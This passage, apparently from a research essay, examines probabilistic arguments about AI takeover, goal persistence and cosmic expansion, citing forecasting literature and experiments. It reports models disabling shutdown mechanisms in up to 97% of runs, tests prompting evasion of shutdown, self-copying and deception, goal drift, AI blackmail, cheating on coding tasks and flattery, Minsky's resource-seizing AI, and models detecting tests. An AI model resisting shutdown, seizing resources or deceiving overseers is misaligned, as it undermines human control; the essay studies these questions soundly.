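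Harms was replying to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The blogger gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the systems can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because each number was conditional on the earlier stages. The blogger added that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of all the steps an argument needs.

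Harms answered that calling a number conditional doesn't guarantee that the forecaster has imagined the condition. Harms split humanity's survival into 100 separate years to show the danger of choosing a safe-sounding number for each stage. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable chance of surviving that year. But 99% for every year implies a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone within the century.

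Predictions about persistence are especially vulnerable to this mistake. If we divide a billion years into ten periods and give an AI a 99% chance of lasting through each, it has a 90% chance of lasting to the end. If we divide the same billion years into 1,000 periods and still give it 99% for each, the chance is 0.004%. The world is the same in both cases, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing a hazard rate first and calculating the probability for each period from it.

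Carlsmith anticipated the problem and tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence that the longer version is unbiased, because Carlsmith had tried to make the two consistent. Carlsmith also noted that a short argument can hide steps it needs. The statement "AI will fill the galaxy" has only one stage, but it can come true only if somebody builds the AI.

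The fallacy is a good reason not to treat 21% as a measurement, but it isn't evidence for a higher number. To defend 90% for the seven-step chain, a forecaster would need to justify about 98.5% confidence in each step. Physics might justify that much confidence that space travel is feasible, but we have nothing comparable to show that an AI's goals would persist.

### Many routes to the same end

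Another reply is that the conclusion may not need the listed steps. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) addressed readers who thought that AI catastrophe required an unlikely series of events. Soares argued that survival requires such a series, and put the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes at over 90%. On this view, researchers would have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. At least one leading organisation would need enough time to build a safe system, and its managers would have to distinguish real solutions from false ones. Governments would also have to avoid disrupting the work.

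If humanity had to meet ten such requirements, each independent and 80% likely, it would meet them all only 11% of the time. Multiplying probabilities therefore gives as much reason to doubt survival as to doubt catastrophe. Soares accepts that the requirements are not independent, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably do better at the others. So adding more problems to the list can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that Soares has misjudged humanity's competence.

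A commenter, titotal, pointed out that Soares took it almost for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and didn't list this as a premise. Many routes might lead to catastrophe and still all depend on the same doubtful step.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years, all of which must fail for AI to destroy us. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems did appear, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

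| Chance that each protection works, if the earlier ones have failed | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 66% |

The optimist's and pessimist's estimates in this table differ by a factor of nine for each protection, but by a factor of 6,561 for the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues reject the optimist's numbers because each protection faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would have to last for thousands of years while many countries and companies had reasons to break it.

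Soares multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right, and Cappelen and colleagues do the same for the things that must go wrong. Both methods are valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. A skilled advocate of either side can make the list longer, so its length is weak evidence of whether its conclusion is likely.

Suppose that expansion through space always requires three steps: capable AI, feasible space travel and a pattern that lasts. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%. Expansion by a single AI in control also requires the four remaining steps, which have a combined chance of 41%, so this route has a 21% chance overall. Now suppose that if the three shared steps are met but this route fails, competition between several AIs has a 41% chance of leading to expansion. Given the shared steps, the chance that at least one route succeeds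 is 65%, and multiplying by 51% gives 33% overall. More routes would raise the total further, but never above 51%, because every route needs the same three steps.

The additional route also supports a weaker claim, because competing AIs might fill the galaxy without any of them keeping its original goals. That outcome would confirm the prediction of expansion but refute the prediction that one AI stays in control. The argument from many routes therefore supports general predictions about how AIs behave better than detailed predictions about what is inside them, such as their goals.

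### When the steps depend on each other

The figure of 21% assumes that each step stays at 80% however many earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose instead that some hidden fact affects all seven, such as how reliably very advanced AI can carry out long-term plans. A forecaster has 70% credence that it is reliable, in which case every step is 95% likely, and 30% credence that it isn't, in which case every step is 45% likely. Each step considered alone still has an average probability of 80%, since 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%. But the chain now has a much higher probability:

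0.7 × 0.95⁷ + 0.3 × 0.45⁷ = 49%

The probability more than doubles because success at one step is evidence that the others will succeed too. If the first step succeeds, the forecaster should think advanced AI is more likely to be reliable, and so give the second step a higher probability. The correct conditional probabilities are 80%, 87%, 91%, 93%, 94%, 94% and 95%, and their product is 49%. Using 80% for all seven steps would be an example of the failure to update that Yudkowsky describes.

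This correction can't raise the probability of success above 80%, however closely the seven steps depend on each other. Each step averages 80%, and a conclusion can't be more likely than any step it needs. In this example the limit is lower, because there is a 30% chance that AI is unreliable, in which case success is almost impossible. If we learned that AI was reliable, the probability of success would rise to 70%, and if we learned that it wasn't, the probability would fall to 0.4%. Evidence about whether AI is reliable would change our estimate more than equally good evidence about any single step.

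Some steps probably work against each other. Halting technological progress, for example, could help an institution keep its goals but prevent it from expanding. Suppose half of all controlling AIs are cautious, with a 100% chance of keeping their goals and a 60% chance of expanding. The other half are bold, with a 60% chance of keeping their goals and a 100% chance of expanding. The average chance of each step is 80%, but the chance that an AI both keeps its goals and expands is 60%, compared with 64% if the steps were independent. Dependence between steps therefore doesn't always make a cosmic prediction more likely.

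### When the argument itself may be wrong

A forecaster could estimate every step carefully and still have left something out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the predicted outcome and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

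Suppose an argument gives a 95% probability that an AI will expand through space. If there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and only a 5% chance of expansion if it is, the overall chance of expansion is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 68%. But the AI might well expand even if the argument is flawed. If the chance of expansion in that case were 50% instead of 5%, the overall chance would be about 82%.

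Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in very small risks, where the effect is much larger. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure.

In one real case, some physicists asked whether a particle collider might create a form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety study put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. This is the chance that the study is flawed, not the chance of a disaster, but it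 is too large for the study's figure to be taken at face value.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds: an inadequate theory, a model that applies the theory badly, and a mistake in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, for example, rested on an inadequate theory. He calculated from the planet's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but its true age is about 4.5 billion years. The estimate failed largely because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth, and checking the calculation would not have revealed this.

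We can apply the same division to the theorems about power-seeking. A proof can make the calculation almost certain, but it can't show that a future AI will behave like an ideally rational agent, or that a finite decision tree is a good model of a galaxy. If the theory has an 80% chance of being right, the model has an 80% chance given the theory, and the calculation has a 99% chance, then the whole argument has a 63% chance of being sound. Even a certain calculation would raise that by less than one percentage point.

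A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. Physical theory suggests that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should still keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced similar black holes that could be trapped inside planets and stars. If it were stable and neutral, the long lives of certain dense stars would show that it could grow only very slowly inside the Earth.

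Cosmic predictions have less protection of this kind. The arguments from convergence and selection both support expansion. If each had an independent 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be only 9%. But selection needs competitors, so in a world with a singleton, the argument from selection can't make up for a flaw in the argument from convergence.

### Confident predictions of the opposite

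If each of seven steps has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 21% chance of holding and a 79% chance of breaking somewhere. That 79% is divided among very different futures, each less likely than the original prediction. There is a 20% chance that people never build capable enough agents, a 16% chance that they do but none gains lasting control, and a 13% chance that one gains control but its goals change before it expands. The chance that the chain first breaks at any given later step is smaller still.

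A prediction that a long-lived AI would benefit humanity also depends on a chain of steps. Its designers must choose a good goal, the AI must learn the goal they intended, and it must keep that goal for as long as the prediction covers. It must also interpret the goal well in situations that nobody foresaw, and avoid being replaced by another power. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is 33%. A prediction that the AI would be harmless might need fewer steps, since an AI that did nothing would satisfy it. But over a billion years, the AI would still have to remain harmless through every change in its goals and circumstances.

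The prediction that an AI would soon lose control is easier to defend than the prediction that it would keep it, because any one of many causes could end its control. The seven-step chain fails if any step fails, and a forecaster who doubts the chain doesn't need to say which one would. But to be 99% sure that an AI in control would lose it within a million years, a forecaster would have to be confident that no AI could bring its hazard rate close to zero, which means almost ruling out the kind of stability that Forethought describes.

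Ord and colleagues similarly argue that doubt about an argument raises a probability that was close to zero and lowers one that was close to 100%, but makes little difference to a middling estimate. Anyone who says that cosmic expansion is almost certain, or almost impossible, therefore has to show that their argument is extremely unlikely to contain a mistake.

### Where most of the uncertainty lies

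The seven steps shouldn't all get the same probability. We can test how much the uncertainty in one step matters by moving its probability across its reasonable range and seeing how much the final answer changes. Going from 90% to 99% raises the answer by a tenth, while going from 1% to 90% raises it ninetyfold.

The feasibility of expansion probably has the narrowest range of plausible estimates, because it depends mainly on physics and engineering. Capable agents also seem fairly likely to be built, given enough time. Carlsmith's 65% estimate covered only the period up to 2070, and Cappelen and colleagues note that the usual technical doubts about AI progress may matter more over decades than over millennia. A permanent ban or an earlier catastrophe could still prevent anyone from building such agents.

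Whether one agent would keep control is harder to judge, because it depends on whether competition between powers ends. Whether the AI would have a rival is uncertain for the same reason, and also because we don't know whether there are aliens within reach. Whether the AI's goals would favour expansion is uncertain because convergence is still disputed, though evidence about how people train AI systems could eventually narrow the range of plausible answers.

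The two steps about persistence have the widest range, because plausible hazard rates differ by many powers of ten. They also depend far more on the length of the prediction than the other steps do. If the other six steps each have an 80% chance and the pattern then has a hazard rate of 1 in 100 million per year, the whole chain has a 26% chance of holding for a million years and about a 1 in 80,000 chance of holding for a billion. With a hazard rate of 1 in a trillion per year, the chance would be 26% for either period.

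## Whether the claims can be tested on Earth

Nobody can wait a billion years to see whether an AI keeps its goals. Plausible hazard rates differ by many powers of ten, and to narrow the range we need something we can observe now that would look different if the prediction were wrong. Some critics think arguments about advanced AI offer no such observation.

### A charge aimed at takeover

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and were answering people who say their work will destroy the world. They target the book's claim about takeover, which is that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have goals very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay isn't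 about galaxies or billions of years.

Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but if the theory predicts only what superintelligent AIs will do, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They think today's systems already count against the theory, because millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

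Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly talk weak evidence about an AI's motives, because developers trained the AI until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning would make us suspect anybody. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office, but we rightly ignore that possibility without specific evidence. The two cases differ somewhat, though. We trust the coworker partly from experience with many other coworkers, and we have no such record for AIs that could take over the world.

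The two sides disagree about what the existing evidence supports. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour in AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and think they look just like the product of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues think everything on the list is distinctly human. If two opposed theories can both fit the same observations, at least one is too vague to test, and the dispute will continue until somebody specifies in advance which behaviour would count as alien. S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong who answered the essay point by point, offers one candidate, the fixation of GPT-4o and some Claude models on spirals.

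S.K. has a better reply to the point about everyday use. No known AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. We should therefore expect good behaviour now whether or not Yudkowsky and Soares are right. This is a fair defence, but it implies only that current good behaviour supports neither side. It would also stop working if AIs became able to survive on their own and still didn't try to take over.

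How much evidence we get before that point depends on how gradually AI gains power. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between a time when AI is too weak to resist us and a later time when it would certainly win and we could no longer test anything. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. During that period, AIs could resist control in some circumstances, and people could see whether they did.

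### What a conditional claim has to rule out

A claim about future AI can be testable without giving a date. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including statements of the form "if X happens, then so will Y". They recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of an argument, even if its author never stated one. This version is often weaker than the original. For example, one mathematical argument shows that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. This doesn't rule out advanced AI, because an AI could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever face.

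Armstrong and colleagues apply the method to Omohundro's drives and distinguish a weak claim, that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain. People are a possible counterexample to the strong claim, since many don't try to become more rational and many reject powerful careers. A defender of the strong claim has to assume either that typical AIs would have different motives from many people, or that people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find this plausible but note that Omohundro's paper gives no real evidence for it.

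The weak claim, that an AI could have the drives, is safer because it rules out so little. Finding a thousand AIs without them would not contradict it. A forecaster needs the strong claim, which evidence from present systems could count against.

### Why the charge is more serious over a billion years

When two theories of AI takeover make different predictions about the near future, observations can help decide between them. Suppose one theory implies a 20% chance each year that somebody catches an AI attempting a takeover, and another implies 1%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should give the first only about an 11% chance of being right if nobody has caught an attempt after ten years.

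Suppose two theories about how long an AI would keep its goals differ only in their hazard rate, which is 1 in a million per year in one and 1 in a trillion in the other. The first implies that the AI's goals will almost certainly have changed within a billion years, and the second that they almost certainly won't have. Both theories meet the demand for intermediate predictions, but they make almost the same predictions for the first 50 years. After 50 years without a change, an observer who started out undecided should give the more stable theory a probability of only 50.001%. Reaching 95% would take about three million years without a change.

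Predictions of outward behaviour are easier to test. If agents with almost any goal have reasons to survive and gather resources, those reasons should apply to an agent that runs for an afternoon as well as to one that runs for billions of years, so experimenters can look for the resulting behaviour now. However, they can't measure a hazard rate of 1 in a trillion, and years of running without a failure would give far too loose a bound on it.

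A claim about billions of years can be meaningful and true even if we can't test it directly. A theory that we can test can support it, as with the prediction that star formation will end. So we need to know which kinds of theory can support predictions that far ahead.

### Popper's conditions for long-range prediction

Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory, pointed out in his 1948 lecture *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences* that scientific predictions are normally conditional. For example, water in a kettle will boil if someone heats it. To make an unconditional prophecy that the water will boil, we also have to know that someone will heat it. Popper argued that we can know such conditions will be met over long periods only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, meaning that little disturbs them from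 outside, their workings stay the same and they repeat the same motions. The solar system comes close, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead. Popper thought that such systems were rare and that modern society was certainly not one of them.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that we can't predict the future course of human history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and we can't predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Popper applied this to machines as well as people, arguing that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results.

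A singleton with fixed goals would be better isolated than any society so far, because no rival could overrule it, although aliens or some unforeseen physical event might still disturb it. It is less clear that it would be stationary. An agent's actions depend on what it knows as well as what it wants, and an agent that is still learning may tear down everything it has built when it finds a better method. The singleton would become stationary only once it stopped learning, either because it had nothing useful left to discover or because it had deliberately halted progress, as Forethought suggests a cautious institution might.

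An expanding singleton isn't recurrent either, since a growing sphere never returns to an earlier state. The closest match in the literature is Karnofsky's virtual world that resets itself whenever some important feature changes. That world would meet Popper's conditions very well. But it is almost true by definition that a system that always resets itself will be much the same in a billion years, so the only uncertainty is whether the resetting would ever fail.

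By Popper's conditions, a singleton that has finished expanding and learning might be as predictable as an orbit, and it could stay that way for most of a trillion years. But what it does during that time would depend on earlier discoveries, which we can't predict, according to Popper's second argument. Any forecast that such a singleton will exist also has to start from our own society, which is neither isolated nor stationary.

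The argument about knowledge rules out only predictions that depend on what someone will discover. A forecaster in 1800 could not have described a jet engine but could have correctly predicted that people would keep wanting to travel faster. Predictions from convergent reasons are likewise meant to hold whatever anyone discovers. They fail if a discovery removes those reasons, for example by showing an agent how to get everything it wants from a single star.

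### How astronomers manage it

Popper's list is also slightly too strict. The Sun will become a red giant only once, so its death isn't recurrent, but astronomers can still predict it because they can see many other stars at every age. The stars in a cluster formed at about the same time but with different masses, and heavier stars burn out sooner. A single cluster therefore shows some stars still in their stable phase, others swelling and others already dead. The theory of stars has to fit every cluster observed, so it has had many chances to fail.

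Nobody has a comparable collection of AIs. The oldest systems that could qualify are a few years old, and nobody has one that is a million or a billion years old. Searching for alien technology is the only way to look for machines that old. Forethought imagines an observer who has seen how millions of similar civilisations turned out, which would be like having a catalogue of stars.

Astronomers can also make useful predictions where exact ones are impossible. Planetary orbits are chaotic, so an error in a planet's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. No measurement will ever be precise enough for astronomers to predict where the Earth will be in its orbit a billion years from now.

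Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau (2009) got round this in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*. They simulated the solar system 2,501 times over five billion years, varying the size of Mercury's starting orbit by less than a metre, so that every version fit the measurements. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun. In one run, the orbits of the inner planets became unstable about 3.3 billion years from now, after which Mercury, Mars or Venus could collide with the Earth.

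The 1% is a real forecast, although nobody can say which of the 2,501 futures is ours. It is credible because the equations of gravity have passed many other tests and the only large uncertainty was about the starting point. If someone simulated 2,501 AI civilisations and counted how many kept their goals, the count would only reflect the programmers' assumptions, because it would depend on a rule for how goals change and nobody has tested such a rule.

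### Testing the parts on present models

For now, experimenters can at best test the steps of the argument separately. One step is that training an AI to succeed at its tasks gives it convergent instrumental goals. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces a test of this called InstrumentalEval, which gives a language model 76 tasks that might prompt it to evade shutdown, hack computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, deceive people or pretend to share its developers' aims. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and 0.5 or more counts as positive. He and colleagues expected more of this behaviour from models trained directly by reinforcement learning, because it rewards whatever strategy works.

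That is an intermediate prediction of the kind Barnett and colleagues ask for, and Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested a version of it in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They gave the 76 tasks to 16 versions of one openly available model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check.

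| Point in training | Share of answers with instrumental reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

Instrumental reasoning became more common early in reinforcement learning and much less common later. Between the end of imitation training and the final version, 13 tasks stopped producing it and three started. If changes in the two directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell overall in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

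The peak is less certain than the fall, because when Alparslan and colleagues had a different model judge the same answers, the two judges agreed on only 55% of them at step 200, compared with 88% for the final version. The scores also measure only whether the reasoning appeared in the text, which doesn't establish whether the model has a corresponding goal.

Even so, the result counts against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning produces more power-seeking. A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that the argument never applied to this training, because a model has little use for survival or resources when solving short problems with checkable answers. That may well be right, but the reply would be more convincing if someone had made it before the experiment. Defenders also now need to specify which kinds of training the argument does apply to.

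Shutdown experiments come closer to Omohundro's example of the chess robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, even when they were told not to interfere. In some set-ups this happened in up to 97% of runs.

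The figure varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind made it clear to the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the models had misjudged which instruction mattered more, and were not protecting themselves to achieve some further goal. The result is also compatible with Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that appears unless something explicitly counteracts it. But if one clear sentence can counteract a drive, the drive is a poor basis for predicting what an AI will do after a billion years of further instructions and redesigns.

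Experiments on goal drift directly test whether models keep their goals over time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models trade in a simulated stock market. Each agent received a goal at the start and then faced pressure to pursue a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software around it, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but all the models drifted to some degree. As the record of earlier events grew longer, they became more likely to continue the patterns in it.

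If a model processes 50 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take a little over half an hour. A billion years is about 16 trillion times as long. Modern agents work for longer than half an hour, but even if an agent kept its goal through a year of continuous work, we would still have to extrapolate by a factor of a billion.

Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. The newer models mostly resisted the pressure, but many of them drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed. This matters because an institution that lasts for a billion years will hand its work on an enormous number of times. Forethought's proposal to start fresh copies of the original mind for important decisions is partly a defence against inherited drift, and experimenters could test how well it works on present models.

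A simulation of the far future would need a tested rule for how goals change, and none of these experiments supplies one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, takes a step towards such a rule by offering a mathematical framework for why traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts, for example, that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Researchers can check this by training models in more and less varied ways, which takes weeks or months. If the framework survives such tests, it could help researchers forecast which goals an AI will start with, but not how long the AI will keep them once training is over.

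### How predictions about AI have fared

Predictions we can already check give some idea of how much to trust those we can't. Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among dates up to 2100, the experts' estimates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of all the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

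An outsider made better early predictions about artificial intelligence than some leading experts did. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, included some of the leading experts on computing. They hoped that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues consider this one of the most mistaken predictions of its time, even though it looked like one of the most reliable. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, ridiculed the field in 1965 and correctly predicted many of its later difficulties.

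The inventor Ray Kurzweil did better with predictions he published in 1999 about 2009. Because the forecasts covered only ten years, other people could check them. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements and found 42% of them true or mostly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for such specific claims. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned put his score at 102 out of 108.

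Armstrong and colleagues attribute much of this to the kind of task involved. Research on expertise finds that experts do well when they judge things rather than behaviour, face the same problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts an AI's conduct over a billion years has none of these advantages, unlike an astronomer who predicts eclipses, and should expect to be overconfident, as nearly all the predictors in the study were. Armstrong and colleagues trust explicit models more than intuition, which gives some support to calculations of how fast a sphere of probes could grow, but no such model exists for what an AI would want.

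They also distinguish problems that yield to enough work and money, which they call grind, from problems that need a new idea, which they call insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but their estimates for insight are much less reliable. Their example of insight, in 2014, was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. They asked how anyone would predict when mathematicians will solve it.

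Forecasters tried to predict when the Riemann Hypothesis would be proved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s as late as July 2026, and to 2035 in mid-November. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The proof came out on 20 November 2026. The Metaculus forecasters had a precisely defined question and plenty of recent evidence, but just days earlier they were still wrong by about nine years.

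### The AI that was supposed to seize the Earth

The Riemann hypothesis also appears in a thought experiment usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI told to settle the hypothesis takes over all the Earth's resources to build computers that will help. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces the idea to Minsky only tentatively, and describes a version in which the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Bostrom used a similar scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

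AI has now helped to settle the hypothesis without seizing anything. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

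An earlier attempt looks even more like Minsky's story. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had told an unreleased version of Claude to take a real stab at the hypothesis. Claude failed. An AI that has just failed at its task has the most to gain from more computers, but the attempt produced an improved result on a related problem.

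This doesn't refute the prediction, because the prediction is conditional. It is that an AI will seize the Earth's resources if settling the hypothesis is its only final goal, it is able to seize them, and it expects the gain to outweigh the losses and risks. Nobody has shown that Claude met any of these conditions. Similarly, a glass sitting safely on a table doesn't refute the claim that it would break if it fell from the roof. But we believe that claim because we have seen other glasses break when they fell, and nobody has seen an AI that meets Minsky's conditions.

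Defending a claim by appealing to its conditions also weakens the case for it. Minsky's example is persuasive largely because it suggests that a machine clever enough for such a problem, and set to work on it, would be dangerous. That suggestion now looks weaker. Suppose a forecaster had 30% credence in a theory on which an AI able to prove the hypothesis would have a 50% chance of trying to seize resources first, and 70% in a theory on which the chance was 2%. If an AI then proved the hypothesis without trying to seize resources, credence in the first theory should fall to about 18%. A forecaster whose theory made no prediction about such an AI has no reason to lower their credence in it, but can't claim the example as support either.

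Each added condition also means the prediction covers fewer AIs. The prediction could be true of every AI that meets all the conditions and still be a bad guide to what very capable AIs do, if few of them ever meet those conditions.

The proof also bears on how much incentive an AI would have to take over the world. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's timeline of advances runs from 6 October to 16 November, under six weeks. If an AI already has a 90% chance of solving a problem with the computers it has, taking over the world can add at most ten percentage points to that chance. Minsky's scenario applies only to problems that can't be solved without a planet's worth of hardware, and people are poor judges of which problems those are. This limit doesn't apply to goals without an end point, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because more resources always help.

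A defender of the scenario could argue that an AI that cared only about being certain could go on building new proof checkers forever, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The people who checked the Riemann proof were fully confident within a day and looked forward to explaining the ideas in it. Their stopping doesn't show what a single-minded agent would do, but it illustrates how much the prediction depends on an agent having nothing better to do with its resources.

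The same event has also prompted predictions about the near future. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says people had named the hypothesis in advance, more clearly than any other mathematical result, as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything that can be tested, including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI describes the alternative, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. These expectations conflict, and if the two sides attached dates and measures to them, one side would turn out to be wrong within a few years.

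Researchers could also test Minsky's example experimentally. They could give an AI a hard theorem in a closed environment, let it discover what appear to be other people's computers that it could take over, and vary how much those computers would help and how likely it was to be caught. Suppose a defender of the example predicted that the AI would seize the computers in at least half of all runs whenever they raised the chance of a proof from 10% to 60%. If it seized them in only ten of 100 such runs, the prediction would be wrong. The main difficulty, which S.K. raises about all such tests, is that today's best models can probably detect when someone is testing them, and so may behave differently when the computers are real.

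## What the sky says about machines billions of years old

Experiments on present models cover at most a few years of behaviour. A direct test of a prediction about billions of years needs a machine that has already existed for that long. People haven't built one, but another civilisation might have. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites an estimate that 75% of the stars in the Milky Way that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. If a civilisation near one of them built an AI two billion years ago, and the AI has gathered resources ever since, astronomers may be able to see the results.

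So far they have found nothing of the kind. That seems to be evidence against the prediction that old AIs expand, but the sky would look just as empty if no old AIs existed.

### How far a probe could have travelled

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They allowed only technology that known physics permits, and assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. They thought 30 grams was a reasonable mass for a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds more machines, because an acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

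The energy would come from the Sun. Machines on Mercury would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet, make mirrors and put them in orbit around the Sun. Each batch of mirrors would power more mining, so the work would speed up, and Mercury would be completely dismantled after about 31 years. Astronomers call a swarm of mirrors like this a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who in 1960 proposed looking for them. The swarm would power fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, so the probes would need rockets only to slow down on arrival.

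| Speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy | Galaxies whose probes could be here if they left two billion years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 2.6 million |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 9.6 million |
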